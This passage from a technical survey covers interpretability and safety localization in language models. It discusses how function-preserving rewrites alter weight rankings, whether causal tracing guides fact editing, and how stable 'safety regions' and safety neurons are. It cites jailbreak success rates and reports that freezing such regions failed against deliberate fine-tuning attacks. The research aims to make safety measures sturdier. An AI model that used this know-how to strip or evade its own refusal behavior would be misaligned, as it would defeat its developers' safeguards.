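The quotient score gives one number for the whole product and can't rank the coordinates inside it. Kim proves that such a ranking would depend on the choice of $G$, which can be chosen so that deleting coordinate 1 changes $M$ by any amount at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of $M$. This matters for low-rank adapters because some methods score an adapter's coordinates one at a time to decide which to keep.

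An invariant score can still be a bad one, since a rule that gave every head the same score would pass the audit. Kim also pruned a RoBERTa model that judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, recomputing the scores after each of four rounds. The final accuracy was 89.22 percent with the released version's scores and 89.95 percent with the rewritten version's. When Kim balanced both versions first, their scores selected the same heads for deletion, but the accuracy was 88.24 percent, slightly lower than for either version without balancing.

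*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that take another network's weights as input and identify the image that network stores. Even a complete description of the hidden layer that is free of arbitrary choices could be hard for a trained model of this kind to use. The paper therefore recommends evaluating invariance and useful information together.

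### How far real models are from balance

The best evidence for the defenders comes from Kim's own measurements. Balancing every head in eight public text and image classifiers required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. By the formula for $S(c)$, such scales change a head's score by less than 20 percent, so balancing can only reorder heads whose scores were already fairly close. Standard fine-tuning of DistilBERT left the typical and largest imbalances unchanged to three decimal places. The scales used in the main audits, 0.125 to 10, extend far beyond the range Kim found in these models.

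Kim also tested milder scales, from 0.5 to 2. In DistilBERT, the average overlap of the top three heads was then 0.79. For whole models, Kim deleted either the lowest-ranked 15 percent of heads, as pruning does, or the highest-ranked 15 percent, to test the ranking. Agreement in the table is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

| Model and task | Heads deleted | Agreement of the lists | Difference in accuracy |
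|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | lowest | 0.63 | 17.9 points |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | highest | 0.33 | 7.4 points |
| RoBERTa, matching answers to questions | highest | 0.42 | 18.5 points |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | highest | 0.38 | 0.6 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | lowest | 0.91 | 0.2 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | highest | 0.52 | 4.4 points |

Some of these differences are large, but for film reviews the lists disagree widely with almost no effect on accuracy. Different sets of heads may be about equally useful.

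Kim treats the mild scales as the closest to natural variation, but they are still much larger, since a scale of 2 can double a score. The table therefore doesn't show that the imbalance in ordinary models changes decisions. A better test compares a released model with its balanced version, and Kim's repeated pruning of RoBERTa includes one such comparison. Accuracy dropped from 89.22 to 88.24 percent, a net loss of four correct answers out of 408. When Kim deleted the highest-ranked heads instead, both versions ended at 68.63 percent. This is only one model, but in this case the defenders are right that the coordinates from training were close to balanced and that balancing made little difference.

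Like weight decay, balancing fixes only the scale of a head's weights and doesn't determine which rotated version of the head to use. Rotation doesn't affect gradient scores for whole heads, because it leaves the length of a gradient unchanged. But rotation can change conclusions about a single weight or a single entry of a query, unless the optimizer's bias toward certain axes happens to make that entry meaningful.

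Deployed models also don't always keep the coordinates that training gave them. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, which works better when no number is much larger than the rest. Nagel and colleagues (2019) therefore equalize the ranges of weights in neighboring layers first, and Xiao and colleagues (2023) move scale from the activations into the weights that multiply them. To compress a model, Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream before deleting rows and columns. The equalizing, rescaling and rotation all preserve the function the model computes, and engineers choose the new coordinates only for efficiency.

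Someone who then ranks parts by gradient is using coordinates that result from neither training nor the analyst's choice. Kim notes that compression pipelines often combine such steps with gradient-based pruning, but Kim set the scales in the audits by hand. How far these tools move a model from balance has not been measured, and Kim also did not measure imbalance in GPT-2 or TinyLlama.

### Networks built with fewer symmetries

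Another response is to design networks that have fewer equivalent versions. Lim and colleagues did this by fixing some weights at random values, then tested whether this made a network's accuracy easier to predict from its weights. They trained 10,000 ordinary small image classifiers and 10,000 with some weights fixed, then trained further networks to predict each classifier's accuracy. A simple MLP that took the weights as one long list explained 33 percent of the variance in accuracy for ordinary classifiers and 59 percent for those with fixed weights.

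A tool that reads raw coordinates apparently works better when each coordinate has a more stable role. But tools that ignore the order of neurons improved too, so removing the freedom to reorder neurons can't be the whole explanation. Networks with some weights fixed sometimes took longer to train, and Lim and colleagues did not study their interpretability in depth.

Fixing some weights doesn't always give neurons stable roles. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example of two neurons that each receive only two of four inputs. Suppose the inputs always have the form $(s, \epsilon s, t, \epsilon t)$, where neuron 1 receives the first and last entries and neuron 2 receives the middle two. If $\epsilon = 1$, either neuron can recover $s$ or $t$ with a weight of 1, so they can swap roles even though their connections differ. If $\epsilon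 = 0.1$, neuron 1 needs a weight of 10 to recover $t$, while neuron 2 needs only 1. Training that favors small weights then tends to make neuron 2 recover $t$ in every run.

Whether neurons have stable roles therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. Large fixed weights make neurons' roles more consistent across runs, but they also limit what the neurons can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose fixed weights dominate can't approximate certain functions well.

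In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) removed the freedom to rotate the axes inside attention heads by adding untrained vectors to the queries and values of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models. The vectors varied slightly between training batches, and the trained model used their averages. A token whose key points along the vector added to the queries receives more attention whatever the query is, so that direction gains a fixed meaning.

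The models used the vector. In one first-layer head, the keys most aligned with it belonged to sentence openers such as "Considering" and "Given", and the least aligned to fragments of words. With the optimizer SOAP, the change lowered the best loss of two runs from 3.49 to 3.33, but with AdamW it raised the loss from 3.38 to 3.53. Silverstein and colleagues point out that AdamW, unlike the other optimizers they tested, already breaks the rotational symmetry without the change. The largest improvement came with an experimental optimizer and nearly vanished when they used GPT-2's usual nonlinearity, so the method may be more useful for interpretability than for training.

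### Testing a safety tool

Kim's audits cover pruning, private training and adapters, but the same procedure would work for a tool meant to find the weights behind a model's refusals. An auditor would reorder the neurons, rescale the paired weights, and rotate the residual stream and the axes inside each head. After checking that the outputs are unchanged, the auditor would run the tool on the new version and compare the results with those from the original. The scaling factors should include those that balance the model and those that quantization tools produce, with stronger ones tested separately as a worst case.

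If the rewrite only reorders and rescales the weights, one can translate the weights the tool selects in the new version back into the original labels and compare them directly with its original selection. After a rotation, individual weights can't be translated back this way, but one can delete what the tool selected in each version and check whether the two edited models behave alike on dangerous requests and ordinary text. A tool that selects whole heads or neurons could pass this test even if one that selects single weights fails.

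Some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, also give different results with different random seeds. For audits that use them, *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* calls for repeated runs on both versions of the model. A difference between versions is evidence against the tool's coordinates only if results differ more between versions than between repeated runs on the same version.

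## Does a location show where to intervene?

People who locate a behavior usually want to change it, and many researchers test a proposed location by editing it. If the behavior changes as expected, they count that as evidence for the location. But in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, setting a unit that the network never uses also changed the output. In experiments on language models, researchers have also found that where a model carries something can differ from where an edit can change it, first for facts and truthfulness, then for safety behavior.

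### Causal tracing and editing facts

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model carries a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores the original activation at one token, usually in several neighboring layers at once. If $p$ is the original probability, the tracing effect is

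$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p - p_{\text{noisy}}} .$$

If restoring an activation raises the probability to 0.462, for example, the effect is 0.5. The largest average effects across many facts came from MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, ROME, that replaces a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to $W_2$ in one of these MLPs. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6.

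In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one at each of nine layers. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

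These two percentages may understate how much tracing helps. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so much of the variance probably came from the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, a goal that has little practical use and is close to what tracing itself does.

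They suggest that this happens because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

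### Sixteen attention heads for truthfulness

Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steers each along the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that ITI works much better with these heads than with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score because a model that never answers would be truthful but useless.

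ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. If a head separates true from false answers poorly, the difference between its mean activations for the two is mostly noise, and steering it fails even if a better vector would have worked. Comparing the locations themselves requires finding the best possible edit at each.

Wang and Veitch did this by training on pairs of answers, with an objective that raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one up to a limit. Write $o$ for the outputs of all the heads in a layer, listed one after another, and $W_O$ for the matrix that adds them to the stream. The edit changes the stream from $h$ to

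$$h + (a^\top o)\, W_O\, b ,$$

where training finds the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero outside the chosen heads. As an upper limit, they trained the output matrices of all the heads, which made the model almost perfectly truthful without making it less informative.

The optimal edit at the 16 probed heads came close to this limit, but the optimal edit at 16 random heads was often just as good, so the success at the probed heads doesn't show that truthfulness is located there. The same random heads had seemed useless with ITI. Wang and Veitch then edited one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five were as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that rate holds across the model, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work equally well, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

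That editing these heads makes the model truthful does not show that truthfulness is located in them. A successful edit supports that conclusion only to the extent that edits elsewhere would have failed. An earlier section showed that the model's outputs are not enough to identify a unique steering vector within a layer, and here they are not enough to identify the head either.

The equation also suggests why random heads work so well. $b$ is zero outside the chosen heads, but $a$ can draw on every head in the layer. A random head may therefore just be a convenient place to add a vector, while other heads supply the information about when to add it. This supports Wang and Veitch's conclusion that a successful edit doesn't show what a head encodes, but it also means their single-head edits were less local than they sound.

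The experiment doesn't rule out a connection between the probed heads and truth. These heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of the text it writes. Wang and Veitch think the heads might affect what the model "knows" without controlling what it says, but they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

### Cases where the location helped

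Researchers have since disagreed about whether localization helps with unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argued that localizing a mechanism makes unlearning and editing more robust. A year later, Lee and colleagues found that choosing parameters by localization did not explain how well unlearning worked. The question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows where they store a fact. A failure could mean that the location doesn't matter or that the method found the wrong one.

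Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the individual weights in most of the model. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights. They then tested whether an unlearning method could remove the information about three of the groups and keep the information about the other three.

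To measure whether a method changed the right weights, the researchers scored each weight by how much, or in which direction, the method had changed it. They then calculated the probability that a random weight from the forgotten groups' share scored higher than a random weight from outside it. Chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three leading methods reached 0.515. A simple method that was told the true location reached 0.915, as expected, because it could change only those weights.

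SimNPO, the best existing method, worked almost as well as the method given the true location when judged only by the model's answers. The location mattered more for whether the unlearning lasted. After further training on other people's details, the model output fewer of the deleted email addresses if the unlearning had changed the right weights, but SimNPO's unlearning lasted equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

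This is the best evidence that a location can help. It favors individual weights, but only because Boglioni and colleagues put the knowledge there, and they note that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. Their random assignment spread each group evenly over all the matrices, so the other two methods could not have gained from choosing particular layers or modules. The method given the true location also used a different training objective from the others. A cleaner test would apply that objective to the same number of randomly chosen weights, as Wang and Veitch did with heads.

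*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a more mixed result for AI agents. It uses moments when people had to step in as labels for locating what goes wrong inside the model, then trains only the parts it locates. In a Qwen model, this reduced the need for intervention by about 85 percent with each of three random seeds and left general ability unchanged on a small test. The method trained 3.3 million parameters, compared with 15 million for ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections. Fine-tuning reduced interventions slightly more but also made the model ask fewer of the clarifying questions it should have asked. The localized edit failed in Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4 models. Even for Qwen, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the location from the benefit of training fewer parameters.

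### Why a correct location may not be enough

A model may produce its mistakes with the same parts that produce its correct answers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in mathematics, where a language model writes a minus instead of a plus or the reverse. The layers that write wrong signs also write correct ones, in the same roles and the same order, and only the size of their contributions differs. The paper found no direction along which steering could separate a correct minus from a wrong one, so steering these layers can't correct only the errors. It concludes that editing at a site tests both whether the site is right and whether the rest of the network responds to the edit as intended.

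A model can also store a value in one place and update it through others. In the state-tracking models of Shih and colleagues, the bit took up only one or two dimensions, but under one set of rules, four attention connections together accounted for only 69 percent of the update. Someone trying to stop the update would therefore have to look in more places than someone trying to overwrite the bit.

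Some recent methods treat a location as one piece of evidence about where to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses localization to help decide which parameters an unlearning method should update and whether to change that choice later. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) combines localization with a weak trial intervention, then predicts how much a stronger one would help and how much it would harm related knowledge. If the forecast is poor, the method doesn't intervene. Both approaches fit the evidence on facts and truthfulness better than the rule of editing wherever the signal is strongest.

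### Safety regions that depend on the prompts

A safety region is a set of parameters that supposedly carries a model's safety behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. The main practical hope is that freezing this region while adapting the model to a new task will keep the model refusing. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) require that changing the region changes safety behavior, that it leaves other abilities intact, and that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. They tested the third requirement because earlier work had tested the first two to some extent.

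They ran published methods on ten sets of prompts for each model. The methods differ in the size of the parts they select. SNIP and Wanda, which Wei and colleagues applied to safety in 2024, score individual weights by how much the loss or a layer's output depends on them. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of weight matrices. NLSR trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for safety and selects its largest entries. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers. (Li and colleagues count SNIP and Wanda as one method, so they speak of four.)

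The measure of agreement is intersection over union, the number of parts in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|} .$$

They also used each scoring method to find a utility region, the parts that matter most for ordinary requests, and measured the overlap again after subtracting it:

| Method | Parts selected | Overlap of ten regions | After removing the utility region |
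|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | layers | no stable region | no stable region |

Overlap across ten regions can be low even when any two of them overlap heavily. If each region contains 100 weights, 90 shared by all ten and 10 unique to that region, two regions overlap by 90/110, or 0.82, but all ten overlap by only 90/190, or 0.47. Ten random regions, each covering 1 percent of the weights, would have almost no overlap. The methods are therefore finding some of the same weights repeatedly, but the regions differ too much to treat any one of them as the complete safety region.

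Wanda's overlaps are the highest, but this isn't strong evidence that it locates safety-related weights. Its score multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. The weight's size doesn't depend on the prompts, so a weight can be on all ten lists because it is large.

The subtraction should lower the overlap somewhat, because removing parts that all ten regions share reduces the intersection and the union by the same number, which lowers their ratio. If 60 of 100 parts are shared and 40 of those also belong to the utility region, the overlap falls from 0.60 to 20/60, or 0.33. The size of the fall still shows that much of what the regions have in common also matters for ordinary requests, and that the rest depends heavily on which prompts someone uses.

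The source of the prompts mattered too. Nine of the ten sets came from one collection, and the tenth came from the original paper. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, the overlap seemed to settle as Li and colleagues added the nine similar sets, and the ninth lowered it by only 3.3 percent. When they then added the original paper's set, the overlap fell by 23.7 percent. A researcher who drew every sample from one collection could easily conclude that the region was stable.

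Li and colleagues reproduced the first half of the SafeLayer method. With every set of harmful prompts, the models began to process harmful and harmless requests differently in the middle layers. The second half is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers by scaling layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they tried keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge, but neither reproduced the published results. The boundaries also changed with the choice of harmless requests.

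Li and colleagues stress that they tested consistency, not whether the methods work in their intended settings. The evidence on whether they work is mixed. The original SafeLayer and SafeNeuron papers reported that freezing the selected parts preserved safety during fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing the regions they had identified didn't protect a model against deliberate attacks.

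### NeST's more stable safety neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its method records each MLP neuron's largest activation within each harmful or benign prompt. It then trains a linear probe on these values in each layer and selects the neurons whose probe weights are positive and unusually large. The neurons selected using two different sets of harmful prompts overlapped by 90.2 percent on average, and by more than 90 percent in six of ten models.

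Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the same ratio of intersection to union, but for two regions instead of ten. If the regions again share a common core and differ only in neurons unique to each, an overlap of 0.90 between two regions corresponds to about 0.65 between ten. That is close to the 0.48 to 0.62 that Li and colleagues found for SafeNeuron, so much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different numbers of regions.

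Some conflict remains, because NeST already contrasts harmful prompts with benign ones. The fairer comparison may be with SafeNeuron's results after removing the utility region, 0.14 to 0.19, which correspond to only about 0.5 between two regions. But Behrouzi and colleagues used the same benign prompts in both runs, which favors agreement. Those prompts are reasoning questions, so they differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as harmfulness. A probe can use these differences whichever harmful set it is given.

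The selection also depends on the random seed used to train the probe. When only the seed changed, the overlap averaged 76.8 percent, lower than when the harmful prompts changed. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute this to neurons near the threshold and to redundant ones. A list of safety neurons from a single run therefore contains many that another run on the same data would leave out.

NeST works well as a way to change behavior. It groups neurons that respond similarly, trains one shared update for each group, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Across the ten text models, the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) that succeeded fell from 44.5 to 1.1 percent. Full fine-tuning reached 1.0 percent but trained thousands of times as many parameters. NeST also lowered average scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, by about four and five points.

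Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that one would have to train equally many random neurons in the same way before taking this success as evidence that safety is located in the selected neurons. One of NeST's results suggests that the number of neurons matters. A looser threshold, which adds neurons with weaker probe weights, lowered the success rate of jailbreaks further, to 0.54 percent, while a stricter one raised it to 3.7 percent.

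### Safety subspaces of the weights

Safety might not correspond to any list of weights or neurons but still have directions of its own in parameter space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They subtracted each weight matrix of the base model from the matching one in the safety-trained model. The singular value decomposition of this difference $\Delta$ lists the directions in which safety training changed the matrix, strongest first. If the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ output directions, then

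$$P_k = U_k U_k^\top$$

keeps the part of any other weight change that lies in their span and discards the rest.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from fine-tuning on math problems with those from fine-tuning on harmful examples. About the same share of each fell into the span, whereas a span specific to safety should contain more of the harmful changes. Keeping only the part of a change along the strongest directions affected behavior more than keeping an equally large random part. It improved math more, and it also made harmful training more harmful. The researchers conclude that the model is generally sensitive to change along these directions.

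In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned on mostly useful data with some harmful examples, then removed the part of the change inside the span. Harmfulness and the improvement in math fell together, whereas removing a safety subspace should have reduced harmfulness while keeping most of the improvement. For a similar reduction in harmfulness, removing these directions reduced math ability more than removing random ones did.

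To check whether they had simply chosen the wrong subspace, they also compared the weight changes with each other. The overlap between the main directions of two changes is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets of $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions. It is 1 if one span contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Safety training and harmful training push the same behavior in opposite ways, so one would expect them to share the most directions. For the aligned models, the useful and the harmful changes overlapped most. For models with separate safety training, it was the useful and the safety changes.

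The results for activations were similar. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for math problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety isn't linearly separable, but the measurement doesn't establish that. Suppose activations vary by about 10 along one axis for all prompts, while harmful prompts have the value 1 on a second axis and useful ones −1. The two groups have the same main direction, yet the second axis separates them perfectly. Harmful prompts can therefore lack a subspace of their own even if a probe can detect them, and NeST's probes and the first half of SafeLayer suggest that one can. The results from the weights are stronger evidence against protecting a model by projecting its updates.

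### Coordinates, redundancy, entanglement or poor scores

All these studies analyzed each model in the coordinates in which its developers released it. None rewrote a model without changing its function and repeated the search, so none can show directly how much the coordinates matter. What the symmetries do to each kind of part still limits the possible explanations:

| Study or method | Parts selected | Effect of function-preserving changes |
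|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | layers | none |
| Wang and Veitch | attention heads | reordering only |
| SNIP and Wanda | single weights | rotations mix them |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns | MLP neurons survive; single query, key and value coordinates do not |
| NLSR | adapter weights | any change of the adapter's inner axes mixes them |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | MLP neurons | the neurons survive, but their scores can change |
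| Ponkshe and colleagues | subspaces of the weights | they rotate with the model |

The choice of coordinates can't explain the two results on editing. Every transformation in the earlier table leaves layers and attention heads intact, and causal tracing restores whole activations, so the choice of axes affects neither. Redundancy is the better explanation, because the same information can be added at many places in a model with a residual stream. Poor scores also contributed, since the random heads in ITI looked useless only because they were steered badly.

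The choice of coordinates is also unlikely to be the main reason Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace. If rotations $A$ and $B$ turn $\Delta$ into $A \Delta B^{-1}$, the projection $P_k$ becomes $A P_k A^\top$, so the analysis finds the same subspace in the rotated model. Stretching the axes inside an attention head could still change it. Their result suggests entanglement, meaning that safety and other abilities rely on the same parts of the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the effect of entanglement more directly by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changing only the model. With all three methods, models with less entangled representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

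The choice of coordinates may still partly explain why regions made of single weights vary between sets of prompts. Suppose the change that matters for safety points along one weight, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and each set of prompts adds errors of about 0.1 to the scores. That weight then ranks first every time. In rotated coordinates, the same change could be $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The errors then determine which weight ranks first, and two sets of prompts agree only about a quarter of the time, although the underlying direction is the same. A list of top weights can therefore be unstable because the axes are poorly chosen, even if the analyst never changes them.

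NLSR is especially vulnerable to this problem because the inner axes of a low-rank adapter, like those of an attention head's values, can change freely without affecting the product of its two matrices. Two training runs could therefore learn the same product but have their largest matrix entries in different places. This might explain the overlap of 0.01 in Mistral, but the same method reached 0.39 and 0.45 in the other two models, so runs don't always end up with different coordinates. Comparing the products instead of the separate matrices' entries would show whether this explains the Mistral result.

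NeST selects neurons, which the symmetries preserve, but its scores have a related weakness. It keeps only neurons with positive probe weights, so the sign flip that a gated MLP allows could remove a neuron from the list. As in Kim's audits of gradient rankings, the score can be unreliable even when the units it ranks are sound.

High agreement between datasets wouldn't prove that a method is independent of coordinates. A rule that always selected the first 1 percent of the weights in the file would give perfect overlap between any two prompt datasets, but it would choose entirely different weights after a rotation.

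The models from *LACUNA* would allow a sharper test because the true location of the personal details is known. Rotating the residual stream would leave every answer the same but move those details from a particular 5 percent of the weights to a subspace of the same dimension in parameter space, at an angle to the new axes. An unlearning method given the old list of positions should then lose its advantage, while one given the rotated subspace should keep it.

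## What safety interventions need from a description

By the identity that Wang and Veitch point out, adding a rank-one matrix $b a^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$ is the same as steering along $b$ with a strength that depends on the input $o$:

$$(W + b a^\top)\, o = W o + (a \cdot o)\, b .$$

If $a = (1, 0)$, for example, the edit adds $3b$ when $o = (3, 1)$ and nothing when $o = (0, 5)$. A change of axes leaves the strength $a \cdot o$ unchanged, as it does for VPD's subcomponents. One can therefore describe such an edit by what it responds to and what it adds, without naming any weights. The choice between weights and activations matters less for interventions than one would expect from the debate.

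### Where weight edits and steering differ

Only some steering methods can be written as a change to a weight matrix. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) removes a direction $d$ of length 1 by replacing $W$ with $W - d d^\top W$ in every matrix that adds to the residual stream. This applies the identity with $b = -d$ and $a = W^\top d$, and it has the same effect as ablating $d$ at every layer while the model runs. Adding a fixed vector to every activation can't be done this way, because $a \cdot o$ varies with the input. It requires a bias term, which many current models lack at that point.

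*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) turns trained weight changes into steering vectors. The method scales a weight change by a strength $s$, calculates how fast each activation starts to change as $s$ rises from zero, and averages that rate over a dataset. The paper's error bounds account for the fact that the activation may not change in proportion to $s$ and that the rate may differ between inputs. The second source of error can be serious. If $a \cdot o$ is 4 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest, the averaged vector has a strength of 1 on all of them.

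*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering can't do everything a weight edit can, even when the steering depends on the input. Suppose a block outputs $x + \text{relu}(x)$, where the second term comes from its MLP. Changing the MLP's output weight gives $x + \alpha\,\text{relu}(x)$, so the output at $x = -1$ stays at $-1$. Steering that scales the block's whole output gives $\beta\,(x + \text{relu}(x))$, which changes the output by the same factor for positive and negative inputs. Neither change alone can halve the output at $x = -1$ while keeping the output at $x = 1$ the same, but the two combined can, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

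The practical differences between weight edits and steering are larger. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the model gets it. Steering works only if whoever runs the model also runs the steering code. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no compute at run time, but *WAQS* (2026) points out that steering with a nonlinear probe means recomputing a gradient for every token. It proposes a quadratic probe whose edit can be folded into the weights. Steering is easier to reverse, because one can stop adding the vector. One can also subtract a weight edit, but after further training this may not restore the old behavior. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering where it is possible, since one can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. A fixed vector acts on every input unless a separate rule switches it on and off, whereas a weight edit has a built-in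 rule, $a \cdot o$, which may not be the right one.

### Five requirements and four purposes

A description of where a behavior is located can support an intervention if it meets some or all of these requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| It survives equivalent rewriting | Rewrite the model without changing its function, repeat the search and compare the resulting interventions |
| Other seeds and data lead to it again | Repeat the search with a new random seed and separately collected prompts |
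| It beats random locations | Apply an equally strong and equally well-optimized intervention at random places |
| Intervening there spares other abilities | Measure knowledge, reasoning, coherence and refusals before and after |
| The effect lasts | Train the model further on ordinary data, and try inputs unlike those used in the search |

A monitor doesn't change the model, so it only has to be accurate on new inputs and after any further training. Steering has to work on new inputs without damaging the model's other abilities, but it doesn't require a unique location for the behavior.

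Removing a capability is harder because a backup mechanism can restore it, so the most important test is whether the capability returns after further training. Protecting a behavior during fine-tuning requires the most from a description. Fine-tuning can still change any part the search missed, so the list of parts has to be nearly complete, and different seeds and data should produce nearly the same list. Equivalent rewriting matters for any of these purposes once someone compresses the model or selects parts by a scale-dependent score, as Kim's audits showed.

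### Persona vectors and weight arithmetic

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as activation directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes the method. A model answers questions under prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, and a second model discards incoherent answers and those that don't fit the prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers.

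Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared steering along these vectors with several weight edits. Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then adds or subtracts the difference between their weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into separate rank-one edits of attention heads and MLP neurons. Perin and colleagues' own method also needs no fine-tuning. If a matrix has the singular value decomposition $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, its typical input is $\mu$, and $\bar s$ is a steering vector of length 1, their edit adds a multiple of

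$$\bar s\, \Big( \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu \cdot v_i)\, \sigma_i v_i \Big)^{\!\top} .$$

This is the identity again, with $b = \bar s$. The signs ensure that a typical input pushes the output along $\bar s$, not against it. Rotating the axes inside an attention head doesn't change the edit's effect, but stretching them can.

The table gives trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B when the goal was to suppress the trait:

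| Trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free edit | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 24.9 |

All the weight edits beat steering by a wide margin, but this doesn't show that weights are the better place to look for a trait. The training-free edit writes the same kind of vector that steering adds. The two methods differ in where they act and in how their strength varies with the input, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The gap also depends on the task. When the goal was to make Qwen 2.5 more sycophantic, steering scored 90.5, the training-free edit 89.8 and contrastive weight steering 91.0.

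The weight edits also had side effects. Steer2Edit lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by four to six points. Contrastive weight steering against hallucination lowered it from 68.3 to 64.2, but also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 77.1 to 0.3 percent. The edited model had lost either the ability to solve these problems or the ability to give its answers in the expected form. The small drop in its MMLU score would not have revealed this failure.

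### Side effects on refusal

Steering can also do damage that common tests don't detect. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that pushing a model toward unusual behavior can make its writing collapse without much change in its MMLU score or perplexity.

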